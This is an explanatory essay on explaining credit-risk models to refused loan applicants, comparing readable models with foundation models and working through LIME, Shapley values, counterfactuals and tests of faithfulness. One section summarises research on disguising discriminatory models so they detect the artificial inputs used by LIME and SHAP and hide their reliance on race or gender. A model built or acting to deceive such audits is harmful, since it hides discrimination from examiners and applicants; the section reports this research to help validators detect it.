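The most relevant study for lenders, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, had the best average AUC, at 0.764, against 0.750 for the best boosted-tree method, and it beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. TabPFN-3's small lead is some evidence against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. But the study did not include EBMs, so it doesn't show whether a good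 readable model would have performed as well.

TabPFN-3's advantage over logistic regression was larger with less data. With only 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and logistic regression 0.673, so a small or new lender may have the most to gain from a model that can't be read directly. In June, *Beyond IID* (2026) found that tuned traditional methods still beat open foundation models on datasets with more than 100,000 rows. By October, newer foundation models led that benchmark's overall ranking.

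Logistic regression's average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the true overall default rate, whereas TabPFN-3's was 1.4 points too low. A lender using TabPFN-3 with a 15% threshold might therefore approve applicants whose true default rate is 16%, because the model might score them at 14.6%. Baesens and colleagues note that the lender could correct this with a further calibration step.

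The claim that readable models lose no accuracy is therefore too strong, though on credit data the loss is often small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for classification, so a lender has to try several on its own loans. Rudin's weaker proposal would require the lender to do this and publish the result. The result would also help supervisors decide whether a complex model deserves one of the waivers described in the previous section, which an AUC advantage of 0.002 would hardly justify.

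### Images, text and very many inputs

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate image and language tasks. A points table can't usefully list what each pixel of an X-ray adds to the risk of pneumonia. She argues that designers can still make such networks partly readable, for example by having them compare a new image with known cases, though a doctor can't check that kind of model by adding up points.

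Tables with very many inputs are difficult too. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that black boxes may have a larger advantage on them, and one TabArena task supports this. The task is to predict how strongly molecules act on a biological target from around a thousand inputs, and the EBM's error was 16% larger than the best method's. Additive models also lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains. Adding terms for all those combinations would make the model more accurate but unreadable.

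### Readable models that people don't understand

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has argued that simple models often match complex ones only after someone has made the inputs hard to understand. For example, when a dataset had more than 99 inputs, the credit study by Baesens and colleagues replaced them with at most 99 "principal components", each a blend of the originals. A logistic regression on these components has exact weights, but an applicant would learn nothing from being told "your 14th component was too high".

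A familiar input can cause the same problem. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) removed an input resembling a credit score from the FICO data because it made the explanations more opaque. If our lender's scorecard added 1.5 for a low bureau score, the applicant still wouldn't know why the bureau's score was low.

Models with understandable inputs can also be hard to follow. Koike (2026) writes in *BAM* that the curves for pairs of inputs in an EBM are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to one simple, smooth shape, and it was about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets. A lender could also leave out the pairs and accept some loss of accuracy.

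Whether people understand a model has to be tested by experiment. FICO's judges did this by showing data scientists the explanations and asking them to predict the model's output, with 70% of the mark for accuracy and 30% for speed. This measured specialists' understanding, and applicants might do much worse. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy problems in which readable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. A later section describes an experiment on whether people make better use of simple models.

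## Deriving reasons from a model that cannot be read directly

If our lender uses a black-box model, nobody can read the reasons for the 24% from its formula. But the lender can run the model on the applicant's file and on altered copies of it, and see how the output changes. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations all work this way. They don't require access to the model's inner workings, so a lender can use them even if the model comes from a vendor that keeps its code secret.

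Suppose again that the applicant has high balances (B), a missed payment (M) and a short credit history (H). The lender runs the model on all eight combinations of these facts and leaves the rest of the file alone:

| Facts present | None | B | M | H | B, M | B, H | M, H | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of default | 4% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 9% | 12% | 24% |

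High balances add 4 percentage points for someone with neither of the other problems (from 4% to 8%), but 12 points for someone with both (from 12% to 24%). There is therefore no single answer to how much the balances added to this applicant's score, and each method calculates it differently.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is based on the idea that a black box may be very complicated overall but still behave roughly like a simple linear model near one case. LIME makes many copies of the case with some of its features removed and runs the black box on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

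In symbols, LIME chooses the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where *f*(*z*) is the black box's output for the altered copy *z*, and π(*z*) is the copy's weight. The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. To keep the explanation short, LIME also limits how many features *g* may use.

Our applicant has only three facts, so we can use all eight combinations. If we set σ so that each removed fact halves the weight, the best-fitting model is

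−0.3 + 8.9 B + 11.6 M + 2.6 H,

where each letter is 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it isn't. The missed payment is the leading reason, followed by the balances. However, the terms add up to about 22.7, not 24, because no linear model fits all eight outputs exactly. The numbers also depend on σ. If each removed fact divided the weight by ten, the coefficients would be 11.1, 14.0 and 3.6. The order is the same here, but there is no obviously correct value of σ.

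Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. They also showed that LIME can expose a bad model. One classifier distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A lender's validator could use LIME to check whether a credit model relies on similarly irrelevant data.

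If the black box is far from linear even near the applicant, no linear model will be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring and reporting how well *g* fits the altered copies. A more important limitation for refusals is that a lender often wants to compare the applicant with someone it would approve, and that person may differ too much from the applicant for a local model to be accurate.

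### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts and the winnings are the increase in risk. We start with a baseline person who has none of the three facts and a risk of 4%, add the applicant's facts one at a time, and record how much each one raises the prediction. Since the result depends on the order, we try all six orders and take the average:

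| Order of adding | B adds | M adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, M, H | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| B, H, M | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| M, B, H | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| M, H, B | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| H, B, M | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| H, M, B | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 7.67 | 10.17 | 2.17 |

The averages add up to 20 percentage points, the gap between the baseline's 4% and the applicant's 24%. As with LIME, the missed payment ranks first.

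The general formula gives the same result without listing every order. If there are *n* facts, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the facts in the set *S* are present, the Shapley value of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of facts in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. For the balances, this gives

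φ_B = ⅓(8 − 4) + ⅙(20 − 10) + ⅙(9 − 5) + ⅓(24 − 12) = 7.67.

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", is a popular way of applying this to machine learning. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the numbers and the starting value add up to the model's output. Second, a missing input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its number doesn't fall. LIME can violate the first property, as it did above when its terms added up to 22.7.

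With three facts, the lender needs eight runs of the model, but the number doubles with each extra fact, so 30 facts would take over a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights derived from Shapley's formula instead of a chosen σ. With three facts, the six partial combinations all get the same weight, and the linear model has to match the 4% and the 24% exactly.

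The proof takes *v*(*S*) as given, so the attribution still depends on how someone defines the model's prediction when only some of the facts are known. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that researchers have defined this prediction in many ways, with very different results, and argue that this makes the uniqueness claim meaningless. The calculation above uses a version they call Baseline Shapley, in which an absent fact takes the value it has for one chosen person. SHAP usually measures from the average prediction over a set of background data instead.

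### How the baseline changes the reasons

The lender could equally well have compared the applicant with someone who had also missed a payment but had low balances and a long history. The model puts that person's risk at 10%, so they would get the loan too. Both people missed a payment, so the missed payment's attribution drops to zero. High balances raise the risk by 10 points if we add them first (from 10% to 20%) and by 12 if we add them second (from 12% to 24%), an average of 11. The short history raises it by 2 or 4 points, an average of 3.

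| Baseline person | B | M | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts (4%) | 7.67 | 10.17 | 2.17 | 20 |
| A missed payment only (10%) | 11 | 0 | 3 | 14 |

The leading reason has changed from the missed payment to the balances, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first compares the applicant's risk with that of someone with a clean record, and the second with that of someone who also missed a payment. An applicant told only "high balances" can't tell which comparison the lender made. If the missed payment were a mistake in the file, the second explanation would give them no reason to look for it.

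Averaging over many baseline people makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it still depends on who is in the group. If a share *q* of the group has missed a payment and the rest have none of the three facts, the balances get 7.67 + 3.33*q* and the missed payment gets 10.17(1 − *q*). The balances rank first once *q* is above about 19%. Similarly, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background data can produce different explanations for the same person and model.

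No baseline is neutral. A row of zeros would describe an applicant with no income and an age of zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that with an average person as the baseline, anyone of average height gets an attribution of zero for height, however much the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to such choices, and ask researchers to report the choices they make.

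Lenders have a more specific question to answer, which narrows the choice of baseline. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo report that lenders commonly use a baseline with the best or nearly best value of every input. They suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. A lender could also use the closest point at which it would approve the applicant, but that point differs for every applicant and shifts with errors in the model.

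Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline just inside the approval line. A refusal notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and show where they fell short. The commentary on Regulation B gives two comparison groups, and one of them, people who narrowly passed, fits this view.

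This is a good argument, but a single person near the line would be a poor baseline. In our table, the approved combination closest to 15% is a missed payment with a short history, at 12%. Against that baseline, the balances are assigned all 12 points and the other two facts none. A group of people who just passed is a safer baseline, since they will have passed with different strengths and weaknesses.

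The lender still has to decide which of those people to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* tested this choice on simulated credit records. The researchers compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant in the features the model used. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which the researchers had written themselves, changed it for only about 7%.

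They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was especially large. This person had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The figures below are in log-odds:

| People who just passed | Their average use of credit | Share with a late payment | Attribution to late payments | Attribution to card debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 54% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
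| Similar to the applicant | 27% | 100% | 0.61 | 1.14 |

A notice based on the random group would lead with late payments and leave out card debt, while one based on the similar group would lead with card debt. Both groups consist of people who just passed, so a lender could probably defend either one under Regulation B. It should at least choose one method in advance and apply it to everyone, so that it can't pick whichever group gives the least awkward reason.

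### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation compares the applicant with an altered version of themselves, so it needs no baseline person. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. The aim is to find the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision.

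For our applicant, we can read the single changes from the table of eight outputs:

| Change | New prediction | Decision at the 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 9% | Approve |
| Low balances | 12% | Approve |
| Long credit history | 20% | Refuse |

As with the scorecard in the previous section, only the first two changes would lead to approval, so the short history doesn't appear in the explanation.

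Real inputs are mostly numbers, such as income, so the lender can't list every possible change and has to search. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered file *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the real file, *y*′ is the target output, such as 14.9%, and *d* measures how far the altered file, *x*′, is from the real one. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. The computer finds the best *x*′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. Starting from several random points often gives several different counterfactuals. The researchers used a search that follows the slope of the model's output, which works for neural networks. A decision tree's output changes in steps and has no useful slope, so trees need a different search method.

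The result depends on how we measure distance, since there is no natural exchange rate between pounds of income and percentage points of a credit limit. The researchers divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation) and add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Suppose the typical variation is £10,000 for income and 20 percentage points for the share of the credit limit in use. Raising income from £30,000 to £45,000 counts as a change of 1.5, and cutting balances from 90% of the limit to 70% counts as a change of 1. If either would bring approval, the search returns the cut in balances because it is the smaller change. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

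The researchers' first attempt produced impossible values. They trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. Race could only be 0 or 1 in the data, but the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1 but left the distance unscaled, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4. With the scaled distance, the answers became sensible, such as an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

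For both Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it is only one of the ways to change the result.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and our applicant's case shows why. The applicant can pay down their balances but can't undo a missed payment. If the missed payment was recorded in error, though, they need the counterfactual about it so they can dispute the record. The smallest change may be the least useful, so a lender that reports only one counterfactual has to judge what the applicant is likely to do with it.

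### Correlated inputs and impossible applicants

All three methods run the model on altered files, and some of those files may describe people who can't exist. Suppose the applicant owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit, and the model uses the balance, the limit and the percentage in use as separate inputs. If the lender swaps in a baseline balance of $2,000 and changes nothing else, the file shows someone who owes $2,000 out of $10,000 and is using 90% of the limit. The model has never seen such a person, so its output for them may be nonsense, but it still affects the attribution. (A dishonest lender can exploit this, as the next section explains.)

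One response is to fill in an absent input with values typical of people who share the remaining inputs. Researchers call the results conditional Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, but Kernel SHAP simplifies the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that this shortcut can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model, and propose ways to estimate the dependence. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the shortcut is conceptually right and the definition is wrong. They argue that dropping an input should mean changing that input without also changing our estimate of the others.

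The dispute is partly about what the explanation is for. Conditional values can give credit to an input the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on diabetes data. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor might welcome this when checking whether a model relies on stand-ins for race. A US lender can't safely use conditional values to write a refusal notice, because the notice must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

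A lender can run the model on unrealistic applicants, or it can build a second model of how all the inputs depend on one another, which will have errors of its own. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the recent networks described in the previous section as the second model. This may reduce the errors, but it can't settle whether inputs the lender's model doesn't use should get credit.

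Kumar and colleagues also show that duplicate inputs distort conditional values. Suppose our applicant's file records the missed payment twice, under two names, and the two records always agree. With four inputs instead of three, the attributions become 8.83 for the balances, 4.33 for each record of the missed payment, and 2.5 for the short history. The balances are now the leading reason, although the duplicate adds no new information. The two records together total 8.67, compared with 10.17 for the single record.

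### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders mostly deal with this by grouping related inputs and treating each group as a single input. If we combine the two records of the missed payment, its attribution returns to 10.17. Replacing the balance, the limit and the percentage in use together also keeps those three numbers consistent. Combinations of different groups may still be unrealistic.

Grouping also brings the attributions closer to the short list of standard phrases, called reason codes, that a notice needs. Nair and colleagues propose that the lender choose an approved baseline, divide the difference in log-odds among the groups with Baseline Shapley, and report the groups with the largest shares. They consider the calculation practical for up to about 20 inputs or groups. For our applicant, using log-odds instead of percentage points barely changes the shares. The balances, missed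 payment and short history account for 38%, 52% and 10%, instead of 38%, 51% and 11%.

They tested it on simulated credit-card data with ten inputs and a 25% threshold. The baseline took the 75th percentile of each input and had a predicted risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a risk of 85.8%, and the four largest attributions were:

| Input | Share of the difference |
|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days overdue | 31.3% |
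| Total amount overdue | 28.9% |
| Age of credit history | 26.5% |
| Accounts 60 days overdue | 16.6% |

In a notice with these four reasons, the applicant would read three times that they were behind on payments. After grouping, overdue accounts made up 75.7% of the difference and the age of the credit history 30.2%, so two reasons were enough. The shares can add up to more than 100% because other inputs counted in the applicant's favour.

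The lender still has to turn a group of inputs into a reason the applicant can read. An attribution to card debt doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. To find out whether the limit alone made much difference, the lender could raise it, recalculate the percentage in use, and run the model again.

Some reasons will be accurate but strange. In the simulation, the applicant with the $30,809 limit had held credit for more than 24 years, yet the age of their credit history was the second-largest reason for refusal when they were compared with the random group. The researchers had deliberately made long histories count against people who used a large share of their credit. A real model could learn a similar pattern by accident, and the lender would then have to report it. Nair and colleagues recommend preventing this by constraining the model so that, for example, more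 overdue accounts can never lower the predicted risk. On their test data, a neural network with such constraints was slightly more accurate than one without them (AUC of 0.797 versus 0.787).

A more basic objection is that the largest attributions may not be the most useful reasons. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short history and heavy card use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. But correcting card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named reason. If the lender had the wrong figure for card use, the applicant wouldn't know to check it.

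Ranking facts by the effect of removing each one would fix this example but fail in others. If a model adds a single penalty for *either* of two problems and an applicant has both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to have any effect. A lender can guard against both failures by calculating the attributions and also running the model without each fact and each pair of facts. With ten groups of inputs, that takes only 55 extra runs per refusal.

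## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

US and EU law both require lenders to give the real reasons for a refusal, so a lender that derives reasons from a black-box model has to check them. A validator can change the inputs named in an explanation, rerun the explanation method, compare it with other methods, or try it on a model whose reasons are already known, but a false explanation can pass any one of these checks.

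*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* doubts that testing explanations for faithfulness is worthwhile, because it regards any explanation of a true black box as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This objection, like Rudin's, applies to explanations that imitate a whole model. It does not apply to the smaller claims in a refusal notice, because the lender can test those by running the model again.

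### Changing the inputs that an explanation names

Suppose a notice gives our applicant two reasons, the missed payment and the high balances. The validator removes both from the file and reruns the model, and the predicted risk falls from 24% to 5%. If the notice had given only the short credit history, removing that would have lowered the risk only to 20%, which would suggest that the notice had left out a more important reason.

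The size of the fall in predicted risk means little on its own, because in some models almost any change to the inputs moves the output. So the validator should also change some inputs chosen at random, and some that are closely correlated with the ones the explanation names. If those changes lower the risk just as much, the explanation has not identified inputs with any special influence on the output.

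This check can reject a true explanation, as in the earlier case of a single penalty for either of two problems. It can also accept a false one if the altered file describes a person who could not exist.

Another version of the check removes the inputs named in the explanation from the data, retrains the model, and measures how much its accuracy drops. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. Even a lender with access would be testing the retrained model, while the applicant is owed the reasons for a decision made with the original.

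### Rerunning the method

LIME and SHAP usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can give different reasons. The validator can run the method 20 times and count how often each reason appears among the top four. If a reason appears in only 11 of the 20 runs, the lender needs more samples or a fixed comparison group. A stable explanation can still be wrong, because a program that printed "existing debts" for every applicant would be stable even though it ignores the model.

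Retraining the model creates a deeper problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A computer has checked the core of the proof. Suppose the amount owed on credit cards and the share of the credit limit in use carry almost the same information. One version of the model may rely mostly on the amount, and another, trained on slightly different loans, mostly on the share. A faithful ranking has to change when the lender switches versions, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one version. The lender can avoid both problems by not ranking the two inputs against each other, but then the ranking is incomplete.

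The effect can be large. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two inputs with correlation ρ, then adjusts the formula to fit experiments. At a correlation of 0.9, the unadjusted formula gives one input more than five times the attribution of the other.

A lender can still give a true reason for a single refusal, because the notice only has to be faithful to the model the lender used. But an applicant who reapplies after the model is updated may get a different leading reason even though nothing in their file has changed. Grouping the two inputs under "card debt" would prevent most of these changes.

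### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

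The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Suppose one method's top three reasons are, in order, the missed payment, balances and history, and another's are balances, the missed payment and income. Two of the three reasons are the same, so "feature agreement" is 2/3. No reason is in the same position on both lists, so "rank agreement" is 0.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. On COMPAS records, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. For news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top words.

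In a separate online study, the researchers showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide. When one of the two explanations came from Kernel SHAP, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as we saw with the choice of baseline. The validator first has to check whether they measure the same thing.

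Agreement between two methods with similar formulas is also weak evidence that either is right, because they will tend to make similar mistakes. In the experiments, some pairs of methods based on the slope of the model's output consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with other slope-based methods.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This could help if it makes the model simpler to explain. But it could also hide disagreement that would have been a useful warning, and the validator would still need to check the agreed reasons against the model.

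### Models built to mislead explanation tools

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose decision rule we already know. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models whose decisions depended entirely on race or gender. In the ordinary version of this test, LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race or gender first.

The researchers then disguised the models. The altered files that LIME and SHAP feed to a model often look unlike real ones. The disguised models discriminated on real files but used a harmless input on files that looked artificial. These are the shares of test cases in which the disguise removed race or gender from first place:

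| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The models built to mislead LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the openly biased ones, but those built to mislead SHAP made the same decisions only 75–91% of the time. With two harmless inputs instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the crime data. The disguise failed when the model could not reliably distinguish artificial files from real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of manipulation.

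Comparing explanation methods helps here, because models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP. A table of real decisions by gender would have been a simpler and better check on the German loan model. The biased models gave the favourable result to one group and never to the other, so the table would have exposed the bias immediately. An examiner can ask the lender for such a table, but an applicant with a single refusal notice can't.

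An honest lender should also take this result seriously, because its model may behave strangely on unrealistic files by accident. The known-reasons test can miss this behavior if the lender runs it on a simpler model than the one it uses.

### What an attribution cannot tell us

Even an accurate attribution may not answer the applicant's question. Suppose two lenders each use a model whose only input is the share of the credit limit an applicant uses. Both lenders compare our applicant, who uses 60%, with people who use 10%.

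| Share of limit in use | 10% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under model A | 10% | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| Risk under model B | 10% | 28% | 24% | 20% |

SHAP attributes +14 percentage points to card use under both models, because 24 − 10 = 14. But if the applicant pays their balance down to 50% of the limit, their risk falls under model A and rises under model B.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. Second, if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution must depend only on its own function. If the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, then for any attribution and any behaviour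 near the applicant, some model in the class has that attribution and behaves that way.

So suppose a validator uses the attribution alone to decide whether raising an input would raise the risk. Call the guaranteed chance of correctly answering "yes" the sensitivity, and the guaranteed chance of correctly answering "no" the specificity. The theorem says that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves this limit, with 0.5 for each, and so does always answering "yes", with 1 and 0.

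A guarantee has to hold for every possible model, including very odd ones, so the theorem doesn't show that attributions are useless in practice. The researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction to change an input, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the slope of the model's output sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably.

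A good defence of SHAP is that it measures how the applicant differs from a comparison group, which is roughly what a US refusal notice has to report. In the example, the applicant's card use accounts for 14 points more risk than the comparison group's under both models. It is a mistake to treat this difference as advice. A lender can also rule out model B by constraining its model so that higher card use never lowers the predicted risk, as Nair and colleagues recommended for other reasons.

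Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out how a change to the applicant's file would affect the decision by running the model on the changed file. One run is enough to show whether our applicant would have been approved without the missed payment. Broader questions require more runs. In their example, testing whether small changes to ten inputs together affect the output takes about 20,000 runs to detect an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

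### Whether Shapley values measure importance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a more basic objection. They show that even exact Shapley values can give no importance to an input that determines the prediction, and some importance to one that is irrelevant to it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example, which we can rescale to our lender's numbers:

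| | Low balances | High balances |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 12% | 28% |
| Missed payment | 24% | 24% |

Our applicant has a missed payment and high balances. The missed payment fixes the prediction at 24%, whatever the balances are. Suppose all four combinations of payment history and balances are equally common, and the average predicted risk is 22%. If we learn about the missed payment first, the expected risk rises from 22% to 24%. If we already know about the high balances, learning about the missed payment lowers it from 26% to 24%. The two effects cancel, so the missed payment gets a Shapley value of 0. The balances get +2 points, the average of 4 points if we learn about them first and 0 if we learn about them second.

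Létoffé and colleagues would replace the expected risk in Shapley's formula with a score of 1 if a set of facts guarantees the same output and 0 if it doesn't. The missed payment then gets 1 and the balances get 0. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, the problem comes from what SHAP puts into Shapley's formula, not from the formula itself.

Defenders of SHAP point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a paper that cites discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They rightly reply that popularity is no substitute for rigour. A stronger defence is that SHAP measures a feature's average effect, and 0 is correct for the missed payment because it raises the expected risk in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The critics have a different idea of importance,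 based on which facts guarantee the output.

The critics' answer also depends on which output we want to explain. A refused applicant cares whether the risk is above 15%, not whether it is exactly 24%. In the table, high balances guarantee a refusal too, because both risks in that column are above 15%. The critics' method would then assign ½ to each fact.

The applicant couldn't learn from either score how to get the loan. The risk would be 28% if only the missed payment were removed, and still 24% if only the balances were lowered. Changing both would bring it down to 12%. The lender would find this out by rerunning the model without each fact and each pair of facts, as suggested in the previous section.

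It is less clear how often such cases occur in real credit models. The problem isn't limited to tables like this one, because the researchers have extended their examples to models with smooth outputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under SHAP and under their own score on ten ordinary datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The average for each dataset was between 0.05 and 0.84. The choice of definition therefore matters, but low overlap means SHAP is wrong only if we accept the critics' definition.

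*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the SHAP software's estimates. A lender can avoid this problem by combining its inputs into 20 or fewer groups and calculating the values exactly.

### Explanation tools tested on credit models

The most relevant test for lenders is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. It used US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and a sample of 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk was above a 10% threshold. Five companies' tools and four open-source ones each produced a list of the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

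Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers tested the tools in two ways. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model would have approved that neighbour, something else must have mattered. In the change test, they changed the four inputs, mostly in the applicant's favour, and checked whether the risk fell below the threshold. They also ran both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

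| How the four inputs were chosen | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Applicants approved after changes, complex models | Applicants approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

A good tool should score low in the neighbour test and high in the change test. For complex models, SHAP did well, while LIME was only slightly better than choosing inputs at random. For logistic regression, LIME was worse than SHAP in the neighbour test but better in the change test. The best tool therefore depends on the model and the task.

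Some SHAP tools were set to rank inputs by the size of their effect, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. These tools could list a fact that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. For complex models, they did much worse in the neighbour test than tools that kept only the inputs that raised the risk.

SHAP's success here is consistent with its near-random results in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, which tested small changes to one person's file. The neighbour test compares different people, which is what SHAP is designed for. Even in the change test, changing SHAP's four inputs lowered the predicted risk by only about 4 percentage points in complex models, and most applicants would still have been refused. Those models used hundreds of inputs, so changing four could seldom reverse a decision.

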